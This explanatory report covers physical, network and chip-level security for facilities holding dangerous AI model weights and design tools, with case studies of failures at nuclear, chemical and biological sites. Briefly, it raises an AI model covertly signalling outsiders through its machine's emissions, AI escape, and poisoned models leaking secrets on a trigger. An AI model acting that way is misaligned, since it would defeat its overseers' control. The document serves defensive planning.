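# Staffing and assuring secured facilities that hold dangerous AI model weights or design tools

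## What is being guarded, and against whom?

A secured AI facility is a data centre, or a closed-off part of one, that holds AI models whose theft or misuse could cause great harm. Some of these models are general systems with skills such as computer hacking. Others are specialised tools that design proteins, genomes or chemicals. Like sites that store enriched uranium or grow lethal viruses, the facility must let authorised people work with the material and keep it from everyone else. People who plan AI facilities have borrowed from those older fields, but AI models, unlike uranium, are information that can be copied and sent over a network.

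### Weights, design tools and know-how

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, the model weights, adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights file can run the model if they also have its architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, which they might work out from the file. The developer's monitoring and usage limits would not apply to the stolen copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because so much expense goes into producing them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting data and research. By estimates at the time, running a stolen copy would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

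A design tool is a specialised AI model that proposes biological sequences, proteins or chemicals with chosen properties. It too is a file of weights, so a thief can copy it in the same way. But RAND studied only large language models and similar systems. It expected its findings to apply to other frontier models whose files are terabytes in size, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice, and which must be constantly available online, which makes them hard to isolate. A design tool may have neither property. A thief could carry a small one out of the building on a memory stick, but if only a few dozen scientists use it, it could run on a machine with no outside connection. Guarding a copy of a model is pointless once its developer has published the weights.

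Algorithmic insights are know-how about building or training better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, includes among them new architectures, training methods, and ways of running a finished model more cheaply. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen that method before its publication would have had no model to run, but with chips, data and engineers they could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. A stolen insight is therefore worth most to a rival developer or a state, whereas anyone with the computers to run a stolen weight file can use it immediately.

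Insights are also much harder to secure. They are in code, slides, chat messages and people's heads, and the most valuable can be very short. Experts at a workshop for the 2026 report thought that an idea as compact as the attention mechanism, which today's language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call. Limiting how much data can leave the building would not prevent such a leak. Most physical and network protections in this field therefore concern weights, while protecting insights depends mainly on staff.

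### Why a stolen file is different

A stock check can reveal that uranium has been stolen, and police who find the metal can return it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory won't reveal the theft. Any traces will be in records of who read the file and in traffic out of the network, and a capable intruder will try to tamper with both. Even if a stolen copy is found, nobody can show that it was the only one.

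Pathogens fall between the two. A thief can take a small sample, leave the stock apparently untouched and grow more elsewhere, but the sample can die on the way, and growing it takes skill and equipment that copying a file does not. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It based that count on press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

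Pursuit is of very little use at a facility that holds model weights. Guards at a nuclear site can still chase a thief who has got through the fence, but nearly all the protection for weights has to work before the file crosses the boundary.

That would be simpler if the file stayed in one place. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect weights:

- training, when the numbers are still changing;
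- the research environment, where staff study trained models or train them further;
- internal deployment, where the developer's own employees use the model;
- public deployment, where customers send queries over the internet and machines holding the weights send back answers;
- on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines, and its guards and administrators become part of the defence.

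Encryption can protect a file in storage or in transit. It helps less during computation, because ordinary chips need the numbers in readable form. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that the next step was confidential computing, a set of hardware features that shield data from the rest of the machine during processing. However, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says these features offer some security but were not designed to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries.

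### Five attackers and five levels

Most current discussion uses terms from the 2024 RAND study. The study lists 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. The list is based on published cases and interviews with 32 people, including national security officials, security staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats.

Four of the categories are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the access control system, and going around it. They contain only 15 of the 38 routes. The other five cover attacks particular to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers to many queries; eavesdropping and other unusual ways into data or networks; physical entry, up to armed break-in and military takeover; compromised suppliers; and human intelligence, which includes bribery,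 extortion and planting job candidates. RAND warns that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a developer with excellent network security can still lose its weights through careless hiring.

The study sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to stop attackers in that class.

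| Level | Definition | The attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional but opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
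| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover |
| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The definitions of the security levels are more tentative at the top, moving from a system that "can likely" stop attacks to one that "could plausibly be claimed to", and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest level. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations a year in OC4, the second-highest class of attack.

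Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection. Each protective measure was then assigned to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the route it blocks. Feasibility can differ greatly between classes. According to a press release for the study (RAND, 2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 per cent chance. Eight of the 38 routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but probably open to at least one of the two stronger ones, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight.

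The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of established good practice, but they disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scores are roughly the middle of expert opinion. The public record is a poor check on them, because many of the national security experts said that most of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed judgements about what would be enough. RAND offers the levels as guidance and says they should not be used as a compliance regime.

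Later authors have still built on the scheme. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, with 44 attack routes, six of them new. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turned the top level into a specification for a facility with no external network connections.

### Containment as biologists use the word

RAND's levels resemble an older scale for laboratory biosafety. Since 1984, American laboratories have worked from a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publish with the National Institutes of Health, now *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. The manual is advisory, although some bodies use it as if it were regulation. It defines containment as the safe methods for managing infectious material in a laboratory so that workers, other people and the outside environment are not exposed to it.

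*Principles of Biosafety*, a chapter of the fourth edition, divides containment into laboratory practice, safety equipment and facility design, and ranks strict adherence to standard practices as the most important element. The *Biosafety FAQ* from HHS, the US health department, lists staff training as a separate item. The elements depend on one another. For example, biological safety cabinets are ventilated enclosures for handling dangerous samples, and the common open-fronted types protect the scientist well only when used with good technique.

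In an AI facility, the innermost isolated network corresponds closely to the sealed room, and an interface that returns answers but never the weights corresponds to the cabinet. Even a flawless interface does not protect the weights if an engineer has left a second copy on an ordinary server. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among its 38 attack routes.

Biosafety grades protection by danger and begins with risk assessment, and both practices carry over well. Biosafety Level 1 requires little more than standard practice and a sink for handwashing. Level 4, for agents such as Marburg virus, requires an isolated zone or separate building, and staff work in gas-tight cabinets or air-supplied suits. Each level builds on the one below, as RAND's levels do, so laboratories use expensive measures only where the danger warrants them. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety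 in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from the biosafety professionals' association, describes a six-step risk assessment in the manual's current edition. Laboratories are meant to repeat this assessment as part of continuing risk management.

AI developers have security levels but no equally mature way to decide which level a model needs. A laboratory director can look up a known organism in the biosafety manual and find a recommended level. RAND's scale links protective measures to the attackers they are likely to stop, but it doesn't specify which models need which level. RAND described the assessment of whether a model poses a large-scale danger to society as a nascent field.

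The biosafety analogy doesn't account for a deliberate adversary. Biosafety levels rise with the hazard of the organism, while RAND's levels rise with the skill of the thief. A virus escapes through a gap in protection by chance, but a thief looks for gaps or pays someone to create them. Ten years without an infection is fair evidence of good safety practice, but ten years without a detected theft is weaker evidence of good security, because thefts may have gone unnoticed. RAND notes that most of the advanced groups that break into networks stay there for years before anyone discovers them.

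Biologists recognise this difference and treat protection against theft as a separate discipline, biosecurity. The sixth edition has a section on it, which covers the vetting and reliability of staff. The *FAQ* of the Federal Select Agent Program, the US regulator of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, states that no set of biosecurity levels corresponds to the biosafety levels, and that a laboratory's security must be sufficient to guard against unauthorised access, theft and loss. A laboratory's Level 4 rating therefore doesn't show that it is well secured against theft, and AI planners who copy its architecture would be copying a design made for a different problem.

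Unlike pathogens, digital files can also be copied perfectly. Health authorities can fight an outbreak with quarantine and sometimes with vaccines or drugs, but they have no equivalent for a stolen file. Engineers who are careless with weights also don't risk their own health, while a careless virologist may be the first to fall ill, so engineers have one less natural reason to follow the rules.

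### Outsiders, insiders and mistakes

A facility faces three dangers: attack from outside, betrayal from inside, and error. RAND's five classes describe outside attack best and fit insiders less well. An insider is a person with authorised access who steals, sabotages or helps an outsider, willingly or under pressure. RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a comparable investment. SL2 therefore makes no provision for insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The OC3 grouping suits a disgruntled employee who acts alone, but an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed or threatened has that service's money and expertise, and belongs with the attackers that SL4 or SL5 is meant to stop.

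The obvious remedy is to give fewer people access to the weights, but RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to go. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought a cut that large was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND partly resolves the disagreement by suggesting that most staff use a model through a restricted interface, so that few need access to the weights file.

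Defenders' mistakes give weak attackers chances they would otherwise lack. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several routes, including exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, as feasible even for amateurs, because these routes depend more on the defender's failures than on the attacker's skill. Mistakes also help stronger attackers. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

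AI systems used inside a facility can also pose risks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants could show staff material they aren't authorized to see, and that a model could leak secrets on a trigger if someone has poisoned its training data.

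## What can buildings and equipment stop?

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed public design for a facility meant to resist the strongest states. It was published as version 0.1 by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, and leaves many ordinary controls to later drafts.

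The design protects "covered models", which each company selects using its own capability thresholds. The task force assumes a company is close to automating its AI research, so that a model is worth more for internal work than for sale to customers. This assumption matters because the design allows no internet connection, so a company could not serve a covered model to the public from inside the facility.

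*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to a separate initiative. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), a think tank's survey of the most widely used security standards, found that they fit ordinary data centres well but AI training poorly.

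### One network inside another

The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning that nothing connects it to any outside network. It can span several buildings, including researchers' offices, if every building meets the full requirements and the links between them are encrypted. The network contains weight enclaves, and only machines in an enclave can read the protected weights directly. Training, running the model, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) all need the weights, so they take place in an enclave, while other work stays outside the enclaves.

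Each enclave connects to the wider SL5 network through a narrow, controlled connection that lets code and queries in and answers out. An intruder who took over a researcher's workstation could query the model but would have no direct route to the weights file. Each enclave must fit inside a single physical facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly.

An enclave runs only approved code. Engineers must test and cryptographically sign each program before it goes in, and the standard bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types commands and sees the results at once. These rules heavily burden interpretability researchers, who often explore a model by trial and error. The rules are looser in the wider network, where covered models can write and run experiments without a full human review of each program, provided the experiments run in confined environments with few privileges.

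An air gap doesn't keep out material that staff bring in on purpose. AI developers need a steady supply of new data, and an attacker can plant text or code in it that corrupts a model during training or hijacks it later. Under the standard, all outside data goes first to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it and people review what the software flags. The task force concedes that the best screening available is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Portable devices can also carry malware across an air gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a report by the security company ESET that identified 17 malware families that had used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years.

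### How slow the way out has to be

The next layer protects against hostile code already running inside the enclave. Hardware at the boundary caps how fast data can leave. The cap applies to all outgoing traffic, so it works even if nobody notices the theft and no software recognises the stolen file.

The task force has not settled on a rate for data leaving the enclave, but two rates illustrate how much the choice matters. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, is a file of 8 trillion bits. At 10 megabits per second, which is slow for home broadband, the file would take about nine days to leave the enclave. At 100 kilobits per second, about twice the speed of an old dial-up modem, it would take about two and a half years.

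| What leaves | Size | At 10 megabits per second | At 100 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model: 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | About 9 days | About 2.5 years |
| Design tool: 40 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 80 gigabytes | About 18 hours | About 74 days |
| Ten-page research note | 50 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds | 4 seconds |

These times assume that the thief has the whole connection. A thief who kept to one per cent of the traffic on the faster line to avoid notice would need about two and a half years to take the large model. A thief could shorten the times by shrinking the file first. Rounding every number to half a byte would halve the time for the general model and cut the time for the design tool to a quarter, with some loss of quality. To do that, the thief would have to run a program inside the enclave, which the rule on signed code should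 prevent.

A tight cap also restricts legitimate use. At roughly four bytes per token, 100 kilobits per second carries about 3,000 tokens of plain text a second, shared among everyone who uses the enclave. A company running thousands of AI agents would soon reach that limit. To reduce outgoing data, the task force suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, or sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment for weaker models in the wider network to carry out.

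All of this assumes, as the task force states, that the weights are much larger than the answers that need to cross the boundary. Where that is false, a company needs other controls. Under the same cap, a general model would take nine days to get out, and the smaller design tool in the table would take less than one. But a design tool's answers can also be tiny, which allows a lower cap. A protein of 300 amino acids, written with one letter for each, is 2,400 bits. If a tool's users needed only such sequences, the company could set the cap at one kilobit per second. Each protein would then take 2.4 seconds to come out, and the 80-gigabyte file would take about 20 years. This would suit a small group of scientists who look at one design at a time, but not a laboratory that screens millions of candidates.

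No usable cap would stop the research note. Most such notes would be outside an enclave anyway, because research code and discussion belong to the wider network. The cap also does little to protect a model's outputs, which are legitimate traffic. The standard counts outputs among the assets to protect because an attacker with enough of them could train an imitation of the model.

### Couriers and long-distance links

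Companies will sometimes need to move weights between sites, and a large transfer at the capped rate would take far too long. The standard requires such transfers to go on encrypted physical media, such as drives. A courier who carries one terabyte a day moves as much data as a line running at 93 megabits per second, more than nine times the faster cap in the table. Drives are therefore an approved way around the cap, and their safety depends on the encryption, whoever holds the keys and the people who handle the drives. For the most sensitive research material, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that two people carry out each transfer, with a written record and a check of the contents before and after.

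Extra copies add to the problem. During long training runs, engineers save checkpoints, snapshots from which they can restart after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and it found that existing standards do not adequately cover access to them. The cap that covers the original model also covers checkpoints inside the enclave, but not copies on a backup drive in a store room.

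Links between buildings in the wider SL5 network carry research data. The standard requires each link to have at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that an attacker who finds a flaw in one must still get past the other. The devices must meet the third of four levels in the US government's testing scheme for cryptographic equipment. The National Security Agency certifies stronger devices, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them.

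One of the task force's three main open questions is whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, however many encryption devices it passes through. The answer matters to companies that would like to spread a training run over several sites, which normally means exchanging updates constantly over fast links. Under the standard they would have to send the updates on physical drives, perhaps once a day, and the task force accepts that this might make distributed training infeasible.

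### Protection inside the chip

Accelerators, the chips specialised for a model's calculations, need the weights in readable form. In an ordinary server, the main processor (the host) controls the accelerator and can read its memory, so anyone who takes over the host can copy the weights. The standard calls for accelerators whose memory the host cannot read.

Such a chip would receive encrypted data and block the host's access to the relevant part of the chip's memory before decrypting the data and computing with it. It would encrypt the results before restoring the host's access. Data sent between accelerators would also be encrypted. A secret key, built in during manufacture, would let the chip prove its identity and show which software it started with, so another machine could check both before sending it any weights. Sensors would detect physical tampering, and the chip might respond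 by erasing what it holds.

Signed code is necessary here too, but signing each program is not enough. An accelerator runs many small operations, and a hostile host could run individually harmless, properly signed ones in an order that leaks data. The standard calls this a composition attack, and current products have no mechanism to prevent it. The chip could accept operations only in an approved sequence. Alternatively, a company could merge several operations into one larger program and check that the whole program leaks nothing. The second approach would not require the chip maker's help, but it would make the company's software more complicated.

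Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators do not meet these requirements. Their memory isolation and code checks depend on an enclave, a protected area of the host's main processor, and commercial security designs do not try to defend against physical attacks. A white paper on running models confidentially by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the same choice between building protection into the accelerator and extending it from an enclave on the main processor. The second option is easier to build from existing parts, but attackers can still target the main processor. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's newer Rubin systems extend encryption across a whole rack. This helps protect the links between chips, but encryption alone cannot protect the cores and memory where the numbers are in readable form.

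Buyers can't fix this quickly, because chip designers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, and the features take years to develop. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the small number of AI hardware suppliers also weakens buyers' bargaining position. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND researcher Sella Nevo writes that the US government has withheld some of its anti-tamper technology as too sensitive to share, and calls for agencies to license or release it. The task force lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

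Other defences cannot easily make up for weak chips, because the traffic between chips is hard to inspect. Ordinary data centres put firewalls and monitors where data passes from one zone to another. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the networks joining accelerators have no such points, and that they may carry too much traffic for ordinary monitoring. According to VentureBeat, a single Rubin rack can move 260 terabytes a second between its chips, enough for 260 copies of the one-terabyte model. This is a strong argument for capping traffic at the enclave's edge, where the flow is small enough to control.

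The Foundation also warns about management controllers, the small computers that let administrators restart and repair servers remotely. One compromised controller can let an attacker reach a whole cluster. Guo and Tomlinson include the same controllers in their threat analysis. An accelerator that no host software could override would limit the damage, which is another reason the lack of such chips matters.

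### Rooms, alarms and radio silence

All equipment on the SL5 network, and every place where staff can use it, must be inside a "Red Zone". This zone is built to ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive information. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, thick enough to stop anyone outside from following a conversation. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must not open. Ducts, pipes and cables must pass through without leaving gaps. People enter through a mantrap, a small chamber whose two doors cannot open at the same time, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Only staff at the highest of the standard's five sensitivity levels may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must always be present. The company's own security chief can accredit the zone.

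Red Zones exclude wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment. Enclave traffic that leaves the zone, for example to another building, must run through hardened, alarmed conduit even when it is encrypted. Ordinary ICD 705 rooms need such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

Motion detectors and sensors at every entry point set off the alarms, and guards must respond within a fixed time. They have 15 minutes if staff lock sensitive material in approved containers when they leave, and five minutes if it stays out in the room. Weights on running machines seem closer to the five-minute case, since a working rack can't be locked in a safe.

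A five-minute guard response may still be too slow to prevent copying, because the cap on outbound data does not apply to someone inside the enclave. If an intruder found a readable copy and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the trillion-parameter model would take about 13 minutes to copy and the 40-billion-parameter design tool about one minute. Guards who arrived within five minutes would interrupt the copying of the model but not of the design tool. They could still stop the thief from carrying the copy out, unless the thief had already sent it by radio.

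Shielding helps to close off that route. Red Zones must block radio signals and filter the power supply, because computers give off electromagnetic signals and draw power in patterns that can reveal what they are processing. Specialists call the study and prevention of such leaks TEMPEST. The machines that run covered models must also sit in shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, over frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The task force also gives a more speculative reason for these racks, which is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to communicate with someone outside.

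Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it impractical to steal weights through leaked signals because the files are so large. But leaked signals could reveal an encryption key, which can be a few dozen bytes long. A thief who had stolen an encrypted drive from a courier would need only the key to read it, so shielding indirectly protects the physical media that carry weights past the bandwidth cap. It also protects insights, which can be almost as short as keys.

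How much of ICD 705 a company needs to follow depends on what it wants to protect. The task force would apply one subset of the rules to guard against theft of weights and keys, and a larger subset if the company also fears sabotage, escape by an AI system or theft of insights. It has not worked out either subset in detail, and has yet to decide how much the racks must weaken signals, whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how to separate power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that serve more than one zone. ICD 705 may also need an update for AI data centres, which require far more power and cooling than a room where analysts read documents.

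### Is the shielding worth its cost?

Specialists disagree about the most expensive of these measures. A study of algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 workshop participants, ten in person and ten in writing, and longer interviews with eight experts. Some of those with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, isolated rooms and protection against leaked signals were necessary or worth the money. Most of those from intelligence work thought these measures were essential for defending against states.

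The doubters can point to much of the study's other evidence. Participants rated human intelligence as the most serious category of threat, and a soundproof room doesn't stop an employee from saying too much at a conference. A company that shields its racks before it deals with exposed passwords, which even amateurs can exploit, is spending its money in the wrong order. Cheap spying also works well. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers obtained sensitive information in 91 per cent of attempts just by looking at screens and desks.

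The intelligence specialists base their case on what states have done. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device that the Americans did not find until 1952. The device had no power source, and a radio beam from outside activated it. In 2004 Australian agents posing as aid workers hid microphones in East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil. Newer techniques need no device in the room. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in 2014 that they could recover speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a crisp packet, that vibrated with the sound.

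These cases all concern speech. They are good evidence for soundproofing meeting rooms and banning windows wherever researchers discuss unpublished methods, but they are little evidence that a hall full of machines needs racks with 100 decibels of shielding. The argument for those racks is that keys could leak or an AI model could send secret signals, and there is less public evidence for both risks. A company could reasonably accept the protections for speech and wait for measurements before paying for the racks. The workshop could not have settled whether the racks are needed, since only one participant's listed expertise was in radio-frequency attacks.

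The study found less disagreement about the facts than this dispute suggests. People on both sides mostly accepted that security was needed and that measures which slow down work in general were highly disruptive. They differed over whether a given company's secrets justified the disruption. RAND's framework reflects this by introducing shielding and acoustic protection only at the fourth of its five levels for insights, and rooms built to the full intelligence standard at the fifth. A company that expects to face only criminals can do without these measures.

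A company that expects attacks by states has to decide on shielding years before it knows how dangerous its models will be, because shielding is much easier to build in than to add later. The task force wants as much of it as possible in the original construction. Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The essay proposes that the US government build small pilot facilities, which would run models but not train them from scratch, to test the equipment and resolve design problems before anyone spends that much.

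## What have failures at high-hazard sites shown?

Sites that hold uranium, dangerous microbes or toxic chemicals relied on costly barriers long before anyone planned a shielded AI data centre. Some of those barriers failed, and investigators later worked out why in most cases.

| Case | What the site held | What happened | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Anthrax, at a military laboratory | Spores escaped into the air | 66 documented deaths |
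| Bhopal, India, 1984 | A toxic chemical used to make pesticides | Gas escaped from a storage tank | Thousands of deaths |
| Pirbright, England, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth virus | Virus escaped, probably through leaking drains | An outbreak in cattle that began at two nearby farms |
| Y-12, Tennessee, 2012 | Uranium for nuclear weapons | Three trespassers reached the storage building | A defaced building |
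| CDC and Dugway, United States, 2014 and 2015 | Anthrax | Staff sent out live samples that they believed were dead | No illness |

### Equipment that people knew was broken

Y-12 processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year and had a reputation as one of the country's most secure sites. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences around the building that holds its highly enriched uranium, defaced the building and hammered on its outer wall. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reconstructs the night's events.

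The sensors worked and several alarms went off, but a guard still has to find out what caused an alarm. The fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been out of service for about six months. One officer instead used a movable camera, which the rules forbade for this purpose because an intruder can see where it is pointing. The officer missed the activists cutting their way in, although the camera's picture showed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance, since workers often turned up at night unannounced. The officer who eventually drove to the scene noticed the activists only when they walked up to the vehicle to surrender.

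Y-12 had ranked its cameras one step below critical equipment, so repairs could wait. Pantex, a sister site in Texas, ranked them as critical, and the Energy Department required staff to start repairs to critical equipment within 24 hours. Managers at Y-12 received a list of faulty equipment every day, but nobody worked out how the faults combined to weaken any one area. Staff checked that each device sent a signal, but not that all its features worked. One feature had failed, and nobody knew when. If it had been working, it would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone.

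At Y-12, guards were supposed to make up for broken equipment by going to look for themselves. This is a reasonable stopgap for a day or two, but some stopgaps became permanent. Federal officials on the site believed they could not order a repair while a stopgap was in place. A senior security official thought the overuse of stopgaps, together with false alarms, might have made the guards complacent. If so, false alarms were reducing the attention that the site relied on in place of working cameras.

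At Bhopal, several safety systems were out of action at once. The pesticide plant, run by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, stored methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of it. A refrigeration unit should have kept the liquid cold and slowed the reaction, but managers had shut it down months earlier. A scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby, and a flare tower that should have burned off the rest was disconnected until a new section of pipe could be fitted. Union Carbide blamed a saboteur for the water and others blamed routine pipe washing, but in either case the plant had lost the equipment meant to limit the damage.

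At Pirbright, in Surrey, the neglected equipment was the drainage pipes. The main users of live virus there were the Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research centre, and Merial, a vaccine company. Investigators found no fault in the systems that filtered the laboratories' outgoing air and kept the pressure indoors below the pressure outside. The laboratories gave their waste water a first treatment with chemicals, then sent it through buried pipes to a shared plant, which held it in caustic soda for 24 hours before releasing it to the sewer. Because the first treatment might leave some virus alive, the pipes counted as part of the site's highest level of containment.

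Inspectors later found cracked pipes, tree roots growing into them and unsealed manholes. Spratt's *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (2007) reports that the site's users and government bodies had been exchanging letters about replacing the pipes since 2003. The Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, described the most likely sequence of events in *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007). Virus leaked into the soil, heavy rain in July may have brought more of it out, and construction vehicles carried contaminated soil along a road past the first infected farm.

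Spratt's group also considered this the most plausible route, but stressed that nobody had shown live virus was in the drains or the soil. If Merial's waste did contain live virus, the pipes had probably been leaking it for months or years without causing an outbreak. The explanation therefore depends on the unusual rain and the lorries as well as the broken pipes.

### Procedures that nobody had proved

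Merial's first treatment of its waste was also doubtful. In July 2007 the company grew two 6,000-litre batches of virus and treated the leftover cell debris with citric acid, though nobody had measured how well the acid worked on semi-solid waste. Merial's site director estimated that up to a tenth of the virus stayed in the debris. Spratt's group calculated that even if the acid destroyed 99.99 per cent of that, about a billion infectious units would still have entered the drains. These figures imply that the two batches held about 100 trillion units, which is why so much could survive a treatment that destroyed nearly all of the virus.

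Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta also trusted an unproven treatment. In June 2014 they wanted to know whether an instrument that identifies bacteria by their proteins could detect anthrax faster than existing tests. Colleagues gave them a method that extracts the proteins and kills the bacteria, which had worked on *Brucella*. Anthrax bacteria, unlike *Brucella*, form spores that can survive harsh chemicals. According to CDC's own review (CDC 2014), a scientist treated the samples for ten minutes and then spread part of each on a growth plate. The method called for checking the plates after 48 hours, but the scientist saw no growth after 24 and moved the remaining material to laboratories with weaker containment.

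The mistake was discovered by chance. The scientist meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser's door and put them back in the incubator. A week later, a colleague found anthrax growing on one of them. CDC later tested the method by treating 50,000 spores for 24 hours. Four colonies grew, which suggests that about one spore in 12,500 had survived. In its review, the agency mainly blamed the lack of a written plan approved by senior scientists.

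The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax in 2006. It responded with new checks and a rule that a senior scientist must sign for each transfer, but it wrote them for DNA shipments. The 2014 samples were protein extracts, so the new requirements did not cover them.

A much larger failure of this kind occurred at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. Staff used gamma rays to kill anthrax spores, tested each lot for survivors and issued a "death certificate" before shipping samples to other laboratories. In May 2015 a private laboratory found live spores in a shipment. Dugway still had 33 of the 86 lots it had made since 2004, and new tests found live spores in 17 of those 33, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). The congressional auditor GAO counted 575 shipments of live spores to 194 laboratories and contractors. Thirty-one workers took antibiotics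 as a precaution and none fell ill, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016).

Testing part of a lot could never have proved that every spore in it was dead. If a laboratory tests 5 per cent of a lot that contains ten live spores, it has about a 60 per cent chance of missing all ten. Certainty would require testing the entire lot, which would use up all the material. The U.S. Army investigators criticised the regulations for ignoring this uncertainty, since a laboratory had to register if it held even one live spore but not if its material was considered dead.

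Two official reviews differed on how well staff had followed the rules. A Defense Department committee reported in July 2015 that staff appeared to have followed their protocols correctly but that the protocols were deficient, according to Inside Defense. The Army team reported in December that some staff had broken rules and had manipulated or carelessly filled in death certificates, and that leaders had played down earlier mishaps. But the Army team could not say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments. Discipline alone would not have been enough, because the procedure could leave spores alive even when staff followed it perfectly.

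### Divided responsibility and tight budgets

A fault can last for years if several people know about it but none of them has to fix it. At Pirbright, Merial's site director thought it very likely that live virus was entering the drains. The institute ran those drains, but its safety officer did not know that the director believed this. The *Sixth Report* (2008) of the UK House of Commons Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills urged shared sites to identify a "controlling mind", a person or body that manages the risks the site creates.

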